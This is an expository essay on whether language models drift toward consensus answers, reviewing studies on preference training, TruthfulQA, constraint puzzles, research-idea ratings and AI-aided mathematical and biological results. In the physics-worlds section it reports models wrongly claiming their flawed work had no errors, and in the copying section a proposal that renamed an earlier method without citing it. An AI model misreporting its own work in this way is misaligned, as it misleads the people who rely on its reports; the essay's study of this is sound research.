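Preference training differs because its objective can favour one of two equally common answers. In the usual method, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose the original model gives A 90% and B 10%. If both answers earn the same reward, these shares stay the same. If judges prefer familiar answers and A's reward is therefore higher by β, B's share falls to 3.9%. If A's reward is higher by 2β, B's share falls to 1.5%. Judges who preferred B would raise its share instead.

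Most plausibly, pretraining largely determines which answer is most likely, and post-training often widens that answer's lead over the others. Yang and colleagues found some support for this by letting a small assistant model supply single words where a large base model was uncertain. After a few such words, mostly near the start, the base model's branching factor fell sharply. They infer that the narrow paths already existed in the base model and that post-training steers it onto them. But the experiment doesn't show that these paths lead to the base model's most common answer, and the stories about Elias show that post-training can introduce new favourites. No single percentage describes how much of the pull toward consensus comes from next-token prediction, because the same post-training stage had very different effects in different models.

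### Common misconceptions

The best-known evidence that models learn popular errors from prediction itself comes from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. It has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception or superstition, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis (it doesn't). The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, truthfully answered 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Within a family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models were better at predicting text, and therefore at reproducing the falsehoods in it.

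They had chosen many of the questions by trying them on GPT-3 and discarding those it answered correctly, so the test exaggerated how often that model was wrong in general. The trend with size also did not always hold. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, reported that Chinchilla, a base model, answered 43.6% of the questions correctly in a multiple-choice version. Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on much less text, scored 29.5%. Better prediction had made a model more truthful without any post-training. For GPT-4, OpenAI's technical report (2023) showed that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and that the large gain came after post-training on human feedback.

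High scores are harder to interpret because the questions and answers have been public for five years, and recent models were probably trained on them. Models' answers have also become more uniform. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a finding by Liu that after preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions drew answers that all had the same meaning. This is an improvement if the shared answer is true.

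TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and its answer key follows the expert view. A model can therefore score well by matching encyclopedias rather than folklore. That is useful, but recognizing a neglected idea when the encyclopedias are wrong requires nearly the opposite. The fall in popular misconceptions is evidence that training can make a model's answers more accurate than the most common opinion, but not that the model would have favored Wegener's theory of continental drift when most geologists rejected it.

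### Correct answers that are unlikely as text

A model may also fail to give a correct answer because the answer is improbable text, even when it doesn't contradict anybody. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that next-token training would have this effect. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

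Models do better when they write out their steps, but they are still less accurate when the correct answer is improbable. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode messages step by step, and its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Later that year, McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 92% on the most probable messages and 47% on the least probable. Reinforcement learning on reasoning had evidently raised accuracy a great deal. Reasoning models have improved a lot since 2024, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

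The unlikely sentences in the cipher test were merely odd, whereas a neglected but correct idea usually has a well-known rival. A model that drifts towards probable text could therefore give that rival as its answer, which would be wrong.

### A default that the rules exclude

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested part of Zahavy's claim that language models can't jump to new premises. They built puzzles whose rules exclude a familiar kind of answer.

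Each puzzle gives part of a mathematical structure and asks for the rest. Shi and colleagues define the default answer using Kan extensions, a standard construction from category theory, which studies mathematical structures and the maps between them. A Kan extension fills in the missing part using only the part given. If the middle of a chain is missing, for example, one version copies the start and the other copies the end. Shi and colleagues call completions produced this way canonical.

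In the simplest puzzle, the chain has a single object at each end, and the model has to work out what lies between them. The first map sends the starting object to one member of the hidden middle set, and the second sends every member of that set to the final object. An operation, t, rearranges the middle set. Doing t twice puts everything back, and t never moves the member that the first map points to. Both canonical completions put one member in the middle set and have t do nothing.

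Shi and colleagues then require that t move something and that the middle set have at most three members. The canonical answer now fails because its only member can't move. The member that the first map points to must stay in place, so t has to move others. Since applying t twice returns every member to its place, t must swap two members. The set therefore has exactly three members, one fixed and two swapped. Of the 25 ways to complete the original structure with up to four members, only three satisfy the constraints, and they differ only in how the members are labelled.

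The full test used 14 models and 259 puzzles, most of them longer. Shi and colleagues gave each model the puzzles with and without the excluding constraints, in separate conversations. A model's answers without those constraints show its default, and a model that never gives the canonical answer there has no canonical default to depart from. They also used control puzzles whose constraints require the canonical answer, to check that a model wasn't avoiding it regardless of the constraints. The table shows ten of the models on the main set of nine puzzles.

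| Model | Canonical answer without the constraints | Correct answer with the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 97% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 78% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3% | 0% |

The first three models had a clear default, abandoned it when the constraints ruled it out, and passed every control. Across all experiments, models gave the excluded canonical answer only once in 13,300 attempts. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 also avoided it but almost always broke some other rule, so that figure alone is misleading. They were the only open models tested that answered without first writing out their reasoning. The other four of the 14 models often ran out of tokens before finishing. When Shi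 and colleagues gave four models 18,000 tokens instead of 12,000, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

This is good evidence that a language model can abandon its default answer when given evidence against it. But solving these puzzles is much easier than abandoning a scientific theory. A simple program can solve the smaller ones by trying every possibility, and the canonical answer isn't defended in any textbook. Most importantly, the model is given both the constraint that rules out the default and the form the answer should take. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave proposing the constraints to later work.

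### Physics in altered worlds

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) put models in a position closer to a scientist's by giving them observations instead of rules. Zhang described 10 to 12 everyday phenomena from a world with different physics and asked a model to infer that world's laws. In further stages, each in a new conversation, the model had to state those laws precisely, use them to make numerical predictions, and review its own work for errors.

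Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds whose physics differs from ours. In the first, force equals mass times velocity rather than acceleration, so an object moves only while something pushes it. Under Newton's laws, a steady push makes an object keep speeding up. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, which appears in training data mostly in texts explaining why Aristotle was wrong. The third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. Out of 15 attempts in each world, the three models together passed 6 in the first, 6 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

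In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics when they had to supply a formula. To give an invented example, a model might correctly infer that a force weakens with distance, then calculate it with Newton's inverse-square law even though the observations fit a different law.

The pass rates are harder to interpret because an attempt had to succeed at inference, formulation and prediction to pass. A model with an 80% chance of success at each of three independent stages would pass only about half the time, even if it had no particular bias toward ordinary physics. The sample is also small, and Zhang found that the language models he used as judges were reliable in some worlds but not in others.

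Even here, the experimenter chose the phenomena that reveal the unfamiliar laws. An astronomer in 1633 had to recognise that the phases of Venus mattered more than many other observations that Ptolemy's system explained well. A model that is given those phases and asked for a theory to fit them doesn't have to make that judgement. The review stage of Zhang's experiment comes closest to testing whether models notice problems on their own, since nobody told them whether their earlier work contained a mistake. When it did, they reported that there was none at least two thirds of the time.

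## Expert ratings of model-generated research ideas

Unlike puzzles and imaginary worlds, a proposal for new research usually has no known right answer, so researchers ask specialists to rate proposals without telling them which came from a model. In the first large comparison, in 2024, specialists rated a model's ideas as more novel than people's. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers rated proposals from six models alongside recent papers, and the proposals scored lower on average on every measure of quality. The two results are compatible, because most of the human ideas in the 2024 comparison were produced for that study, while those in *IdeaTaste* had already become papers.

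### Ideas written for a study

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 natural language processing researchers. Each had ten days to write up one idea for a new way of prompting language models, and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same seven topics, which included social bias, coding and mathematics. A language model then rewrote every idea in one style so that the style would not reveal its source. Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written an idea, reviewed the results.

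On a scale of 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the system's top choices averaged 5.64. Ideas that one of the researchers picked from the system's output averaged 5.81. The advantage in novelty remained whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. For feasibility, the human ideas averaged 6.61 and the system's averaged 6.34, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

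The human ideas were not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers complained that the human ideas addressed common problems with small changes to existing techniques. Some of the gap in novelty may therefore come from people choosing safe ideas that they could write up quickly, in five and a half hours on average. The human baseline is weaker still in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, where physicists rated 148 ideas by seven PhD students, who had ten minutes to write each one and no internet. The paper presents this comparison only as a sanity check.

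The system also repeated itself, even though its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid them. It generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were left after Si and colleagues removed every idea whose embedding was too close to that of an earlier one. The share of new ideas fell steadily as the system generated more, so another 4,000 attempts would have added few candidates.

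Reviewers often disagreed about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and tested whether one group's ratings could distinguish the other group's best quarter of ideas from its worst. The ratings did so 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gave 71.9% for papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. An average over 49 ideas can be informative despite this disagreement, but a single idea's rating is weak evidence of its quality, so the ratings are little help in identifying a particular neglected idea.

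### What happened when people tried the ideas

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received a human's idea and 24 received a model's. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and the code. The table compares their scores with those the same ideas had received as proposals.

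| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at first, and lower at the end. When each project is counted once, these final differences could be due to chance. But the model's scores fell more than the human scores, and that difference is statistically significant on all four measures.

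Changes the participants made while carrying out the projects explain little of the fall. They could adjust details such as the datasets but not the proposed method, and they made about three changes per project for both kinds of idea. The model often proposed evaluations by native speakers or other experts, and in six projects the participants replaced these with cheaper automatic ones. The conclusions were the same without those six projects.

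The main reason seems to be that reviewers of proposals had to imagine the results, and they often imagined success. One wrote that a model's idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. After the experiments were run, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a much simpler one, and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had raised before.

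This accounts for the lower effectiveness scores, but it is less clear why novelty scores fell by a full point when the methods had not changed. Different reviewers gave the later scores, but that should also have affected the human ideas, whose novelty score stayed the same. Perhaps reviewers can more easily recognize a familiar technique under an unfamiliar name when they see a working version.

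### Looking for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that model-generated research documents were copied and to look for the originals. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system. The other 14 were examples that earlier teams had published to show what their systems could do.

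For 24% of the 50 documents, the experts found one to three earlier papers that contained all or much of the proposed method, and those papers' authors agreed. Including cases where the authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. The experts called only two of the documents completely original.

One of the copied proposals, a method for estimating how uncertain a language model is, was an example from the 2024 study. That study's reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6, compared with an average of 4.68 for human ideas. Gupta and Pruthi's experts matched it step by step to a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. The proposal used the name "resonance graph" for what Lin and colleagues had called a weighted adjacency matrix. The system that wrote it checks originality by searching for similar papers and asking a model to compare them with the proposal, but this check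 rejects only about 1% of proposals.

Experts told to find copying may overestimate it. Researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the experts' score by two points or more in four cases, and the 24% takes these corrections into account. A bigger weakness is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way. Human researchers reinvent existing methods too, so the study can't establish that models do it more often.

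A copied idea can still be useful to someone interested in neglected ideas. Swanson helped medicine by drawing attention to a handful of forgotten papers on magnesium and migraine, but he named the papers so that others could examine the evidence. A proposal that renames an old method and cites no source hides any existing evidence for or against it. Gupta and Pruthi did not measure how obscure the source papers were.

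### Newer models and other fields

Zhong and colleagues gave six models the literature on four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and asked for research proposals. Eleven reviewers then rated 96 of the proposals and 96 papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 points for expected success. Proposals from the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but not on feasibility or expected success. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026.

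This comparison favours the human ideas. Projects that fail seldom become papers, so the human ideas had already been filtered for success, while the proposals had not. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, and may have given lower ratings to work they thought was AI-generated.

Half of the proposals shared elements of an idea with a 2026 paper and half had no counterpart, so Zhong and colleagues could ask whether the unmatched half contained good ideas that the field had overlooked. Reviewers gave the unmatched proposals an average of 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for the matched ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not missed opportunities. That may well be true on average, but if one in every hundred such proposals were a sound idea that the field had missed, a sample of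 48 would probably contain none. The two halves also received nearly the same overall rating, 37.9 and 39.2.

The automatic scores measure agreement with other researchers, not quality. On a measure of how much of the 2026 papers' content the proposals anticipated, the models scored 18% of what the papers scored when compared with one another. The models came much closer on which problems to study than on how to solve them. Llama 4 Scout, the model that anticipated the most, received the lowest ratings from the human reviewers. A neglected-but-correct idea would count as a failure on this measure until other researchers took it up.

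All of these studies concern computer science, apart from the small comparison that physicists rated. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) invited researchers who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas that models had derived from their own papers. The ideas came from 26 systems, including five reasoning models and two that search the literature at length. Evans concludes that models seldom depart from existing work or deny what it claims. This finding is more relevant to the worry about consensus than a novelty score is, because accepting a neglected idea often means rejecting an accepted one. The researchers know their own subject well, but they may not be fair judges of an idea that contradicts their paper.

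Some studies in other fields have no human ideas for comparison, so they don't show whether experts would rate a model's ideas above or below a colleague's. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, experts rated a Google research system's output on 11 goals they had set. They gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, higher scores than they gave the other models tested.

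### Where the ideas cluster

Ideas from models resemble one another more than ideas from people do. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares ideas from several automated research systems with human papers in the same areas and finds the systems' ideas 7.5% less broad (0.554 against 0.599). Comparing ideas from different underlying models raised the systems' score only to 0.570. Gupta and Pruthi found a larger gap using titles alone, with the models' titles about three quarters as spread out as the human ones. These measurements depend on embeddings, and *Characterizing LLM scientific concept generation* warns that nobody has properly validated embedding distance as a measure of an idea's novelty.

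In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) classified ideas by type. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, reconstructed the four to eight earlier works behind each one, and gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works to generate ideas from. Of the human papers, 12.1% mainly aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining existing methods was the main approach in 5.1% of the papers and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. People more often explained a result, measured something or looked for ways a method might fail.

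The task itself probably produced some of this difference. The prompt instructed the models to identify gaps across the papers, which encourages connecting those papers, whereas the human researchers had no such list. Connecting literatures can be useful, and Swanson found the fish oil hypothesis that way. But he joined two unrelated literatures, while Chen and colleagues supplied papers that were already closely related.

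In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues counted the tasks covered by human papers on automated research and by an equal number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the model chose its own subjects, it covered 36 tasks, compared with 200 in the papers. Giving it a list of the most common tasks, with their share of recent papers, raised the number only to 39. The list might have helped the model avoid crowded subjects, but it may equally have drawn attention to them. Assigning a topic to each attempt raised the number to 125, and also letting later attempts consult earlier proposals raised it to 192. The model could therefore write about far more subjects than it chose by default, but its proposed solutions hardly came any closer to those in the human papers.

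A model can suggest a narrow range of topics without favouring fashionable ones. The best evidence that models favour what has already succeeded comes from grant applications that people wrote with their help. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on an analysis of 5,700 confidential applications and 131,000 awards from two American funding agencies between 2021 and 2025. Applications that made more use of language models tended to propose less original ideas, which often repeated earlier projects. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* suggests that this may be because unsuccessful applications mostly stay in private files, so models learn mainly from funded ones. A model could then match its training text perfectly and still favour conventional projects. However, the analysis inferred the use of models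 from the wording of the applications, and applicants with conventional ideas may be more inclined to use models.

### Unfamiliar, neglected or correct

A high novelty score means only that reviewers had not seen the idea before, so novelty ratings are nearly useless for finding stated minority views such as continental drift, which geologists in 1930 already knew about. They are better suited to derivable ideas such as Swanson's, but only if something else shows which of the unfamiliar ideas are right. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends keeping novelty and feasibility separate, because a single overall score can hide what reviewers were rewarding. In Si and colleagues' first study, the overall score correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility.

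Those correlations also suggest that reviewers don't just dislike new ideas, since even expected effectiveness rose slightly with novelty. But the ideas were techniques for prompting language models, and few people have careers that depend on such a technique not working. Reviewers may like an unfamiliar idea on a question nobody has considered and still reject one that contradicts what they teach.

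The best-known modern case of this kind is that of Barry Marshall, an Australian physician who in 1983 submitted a summary of his work on bacteria in the stomachs of people with gastritis to a national meeting of specialists. The organisers accepted 56 of 67 submissions but rejected his. Most doctors then blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that the bacteria were a major cause, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. People remember the case because Marshall was right, but nobody counts the unorthodox submissions that reviewers were right to reject.

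*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) provides broader evidence from more than two million papers published after five openly available models had finished training. The study measures how improbable each paper's text was under the models. The researchers also swapped words for synonyms to check that the measure reflected meaning and not just wording. Papers with more improbable text tended to receive more varied ratings from less confident reviewers, and editors took longer over them. These papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most poorly regarded work. Because the sample includes only published papers, it can't show how many sound papers with improbable text were never published.

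Replacing the human reviewers with models does not obviously help. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that experts had already judged. The models gave reasons much like the experts' but often reached different verdicts on novelty. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes HindSight, a test that compares a model's ratings of ideas with the later impact of similar work. The model tended to overrate ideas that sounded novel but had no later impact, much as the human reviewers had done before anyone ran the experiments.

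## Cases in which a model's result went against or beyond expert opinion

Reviewers who rate a proposal have to guess whether it will work, but a proof can settle that in mathematics, and an experiment sometimes can in biology. People often cite four language-model results, each backed by a proof or an experiment, as evidence that models aren't confined to accepted opinion. Two refuted mathematical conjectures that people had spent decades trying to prove. The other two answered biological questions on which nobody held a firm view, though in both cases other scientists say they had found the answer earlier.

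### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs, among n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing has n − 1 such pairs. A large square grid with unit spacing has about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair uses two points. A finer grid can have more. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along one axis, or three steps along one axis and four along the other. Most points then have 12 partners, which gives about 6n pairs. Erdős chose the spacing so that more and more combinations of steps gave a distance of one unit, and reached n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

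Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3, so he could have been wrong. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes the conjecture as the common belief, and Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in the field had worked on the problem at some point. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

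The model's proof starts from Erdős's grid, where each point can represent a number a + bi, with i the square root of −1. Moving one unit then means adding a number of length 1, and such numbers come from primes that factorise in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1 and corresponds to a move of three steps across and four up. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system, while the model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems.

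In a larger number system, each number has several versions, and each version is a point in the plane. For example, 1 + √2 has a partner, 1 − √2, that obeys the same algebraic rules. The proof collects the numbers whose versions all lie within a fixed radius of the origin and plots one version of each. The proof also requires many numbers whose versions all have length 1. Adding one of these to a number in the collection moves the plotted point by one unit, and the result stays within the radius often enough for the count of unit-distance pairs to work.

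A suitable prime splits into more factors as f grows, so the supply of length-1 numbers grows exponentially. Some quantities that work against the construction also grow, but a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s provides an infinite sequence of number systems in which they grow slowly enough. If there are about n = a^f points and b^f unit-distance pairs, with b larger than a, the number of pairs is about n^(log b/log a), where the exponent is greater than 1 and does not depend on n.

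The amount is tiny, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues. For the extra factor to reach 2, n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The conjecture is still false, because it was about what happens as n grows without limit.

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, both at OpenAI, first checked the proof. They then asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory it relies on, and he was soon convinced it was right. He and eight other mathematicians wrote the companion paper, which includes a shorter and more general proof. Somebody has since translated the result into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the translation is 1.2 million lines long, while the original is 18 pages, mainly because Lean's library lacked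 a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

Litt calls this the first result an AI has produced autonomously that excites him in itself, not just as a sign of what may come. Timothy Gowers says he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. He at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved to learn the next day that it was a disproof. He explains that a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim that this one was found that way.

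### Why specialists had missed it

The result could be derived from existing knowledge, without new observations. Golod–Shafarevich towers were decades old, other mathematicians had used them to build codes and pack spheres, and the trick for producing length-1 numbers resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had published. Judging by the reflections in the paper by Alon and colleagues, people stayed away partly because of the consensus and partly because of the nature of the problem.

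Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, lists what a human discoverer would have needed. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something that Erdős repeatedly said was true, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to see that the necessary towers exist. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. The conjecture would have implied a related statement about distinct distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had by then proved, and he took this as a sign that the conjecture would fall the same way. (A true consequence is only weak evidence for the claim that implies it.)

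Disbelief wasn't the only obstacle. Jacob Tsimerman did try to build a counterexample from number systems, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary", with too many choices to make and little intuition to guide them. Will Sawin describes another obstacle. The natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one different number system and take larger and larger sets of points from it. Every such system gives the same bound as the grid, so someone who tried this would have seen no improvement and had no reason to go further.

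This case bears on Zahavy's argument that nothing would have pushed a system trained to reduce its errors towards general relativity. The model's intermediate results also gave no sign of progress, but it still completed the proof. Unlike Einstein, it had a clear test of whether it had finished, because a proof either works or doesn't.

The training text must have contained Erdős's opinion many times. Yet Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, reports that most of it was an attempt to construct a counterexample. Live in the Future (2026) says that the model received only a machine-written statement of the problem. If so, nobody had suggested that it look for a counterexample. Erdős's opinion evidently did not stop the model from working mostly on the unpopular side. Still, if somebody had simply asked the same model in April whether the conjecture was true, it might well have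 replied, accurately, that experts believed so.

Melanie Matchett Wood's assessment is the most deflating, and perhaps the most relevant to neglected ideas. She believes the experts who wrote the paper would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as much time on it as they later spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. In her view, the model mainly contributed attention to a possibility that people had dismissed. Tsimerman is more cautious about saying that people could easily have done it, because it is tempting to call any finished proof obvious.

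It is unclear how much of this to credit to next-token prediction. Prediction presumably gave the model its knowledge of class field theory, which few geometers share. But its long written reasoning is typical of models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so reinforcement learning probably contributed too.

### A counterexample in a social media post

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to move each point of a space to another point. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed near that point. In 1939 the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed, in effect, that if the determinant is the same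 nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the entire map.

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Harvard University posted a three-dimensional counterexample on X. Human Progress, reprinting *New Scientist*, gives its length as 216 characters. The determinant is −2 at every point, but the map sends three different points to the same place, as Fortune (2026) reports. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, gives two of them, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), which both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore cannot be reversed, because that output could have come from any of the three points. Leaving any extra coordinates unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

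Anyone who can differentiate polynomials can confirm the determinant for themselves, and substituting the points takes a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map. That wording doesn't specify how much of the work was Claude's. This uncertainty matters more here than in the unit distance case, where OpenAI says that the model worked alone.

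People had believed this conjecture less firmly than Erdős's. *New Scientist* says that academics spent decades trying to prove it, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, but this effort doesn't show that they were confident it was true. Sergey Pinchuk had already refuted a stronger version for real numbers in 1994, with a map whose determinant is always positive but not constant. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes a 2017 comment on a mathematics forum that "some smart undergraduate can simply write a formula" that refutes it. So although the problem was very hard, the case is a rather weak example of a model defying a consensus.

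Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, thinks the counterexample isn't that impressive as mathematics either. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports his view that finding a counterexample is a much smaller achievement than a proof, and that it mostly shows there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check by themselves. He is right that a counterexample needn't involve any new theory. But the number of polynomials also makes it unlikely that a computer simply checked them one by one. Three polynomials of degree four in three variables have 105 coefficients together. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁵⁰ combinations. Someone or something must have narrowed the search a great deal, and we can't tell how without a full record of the work.

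### A hypothesis the laboratory already had

The best-known biological case is older and involves Google's AI co-scientist, the system whose hypotheses experts had rated on 11 research goals. Google announced it in February 2025. It uses several copies of a Gemini model, which propose hypotheses, criticise one another's and rank the results. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave the system a question whose answer they had already found in the laboratory but not yet published.

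Penadés and his colleagues study stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria. These stretches make their own protein shell but need the tail of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. A given tail fits only certain hosts, so Penadés wanted to know how the same DNA could turn up in so many species. His experiments showed that it can use the tails of many different phages. Within two days, the AI co-scientist produced a short list of hypotheses with this one at the top.

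*New Scientist* found the achievement smaller than it first looked. Penadés's group had published a 2023 paper on how these elements take phage tails, and the system had that paper. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in different pieces, and that the system put them together. The hypothesis was therefore a derivable idea, much like Swanson's about fish oil, except that most of the pieces came from one group of researchers rather than from two groups that ignored each other.

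At the time of the 2023 paper, the laboratory's own researchers thought that the elements could take tails only from phages in the same cell. They later discovered that the elements also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The co-scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked a restriction that had held the researchers back. If so, its success was luck rather than insight, but a system that overlooks accepted restrictions might still be useful if experiments can quickly rule out its mistakes.

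This was closer to a backtest than to a discovery. The researchers chose a question they knew had an interesting answer, and described it knowing which facts mattered. The laboratory results matched the system's hypothesis, but the experiments had been done first. The system also used a good deal besides next-token prediction, including post-training and the rounds of criticism and ranking.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Live in the Future reports that Bloom pointed out the model had only found existing solutions. The claim was embarrassing, but the work had some value. Bloom's own website had listed those problems as open, so the published solutions had been neglected, and finding them was useful in the same way as Swanson's work on the magnesium papers.

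### Repeats in viral DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, announced a finding made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), about 950 agents, each a running copy of Claude, examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20.

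One agent found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe it as a row of units, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside a partner gene in unusually large phages. When the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, it copies the row into separate pieces of RNA. This resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system now also used to edit genes. The company named the new system ART, and nobody yet knows what it does. According to Goel, biologists already knew about the enzyme but not about the DNA around it.

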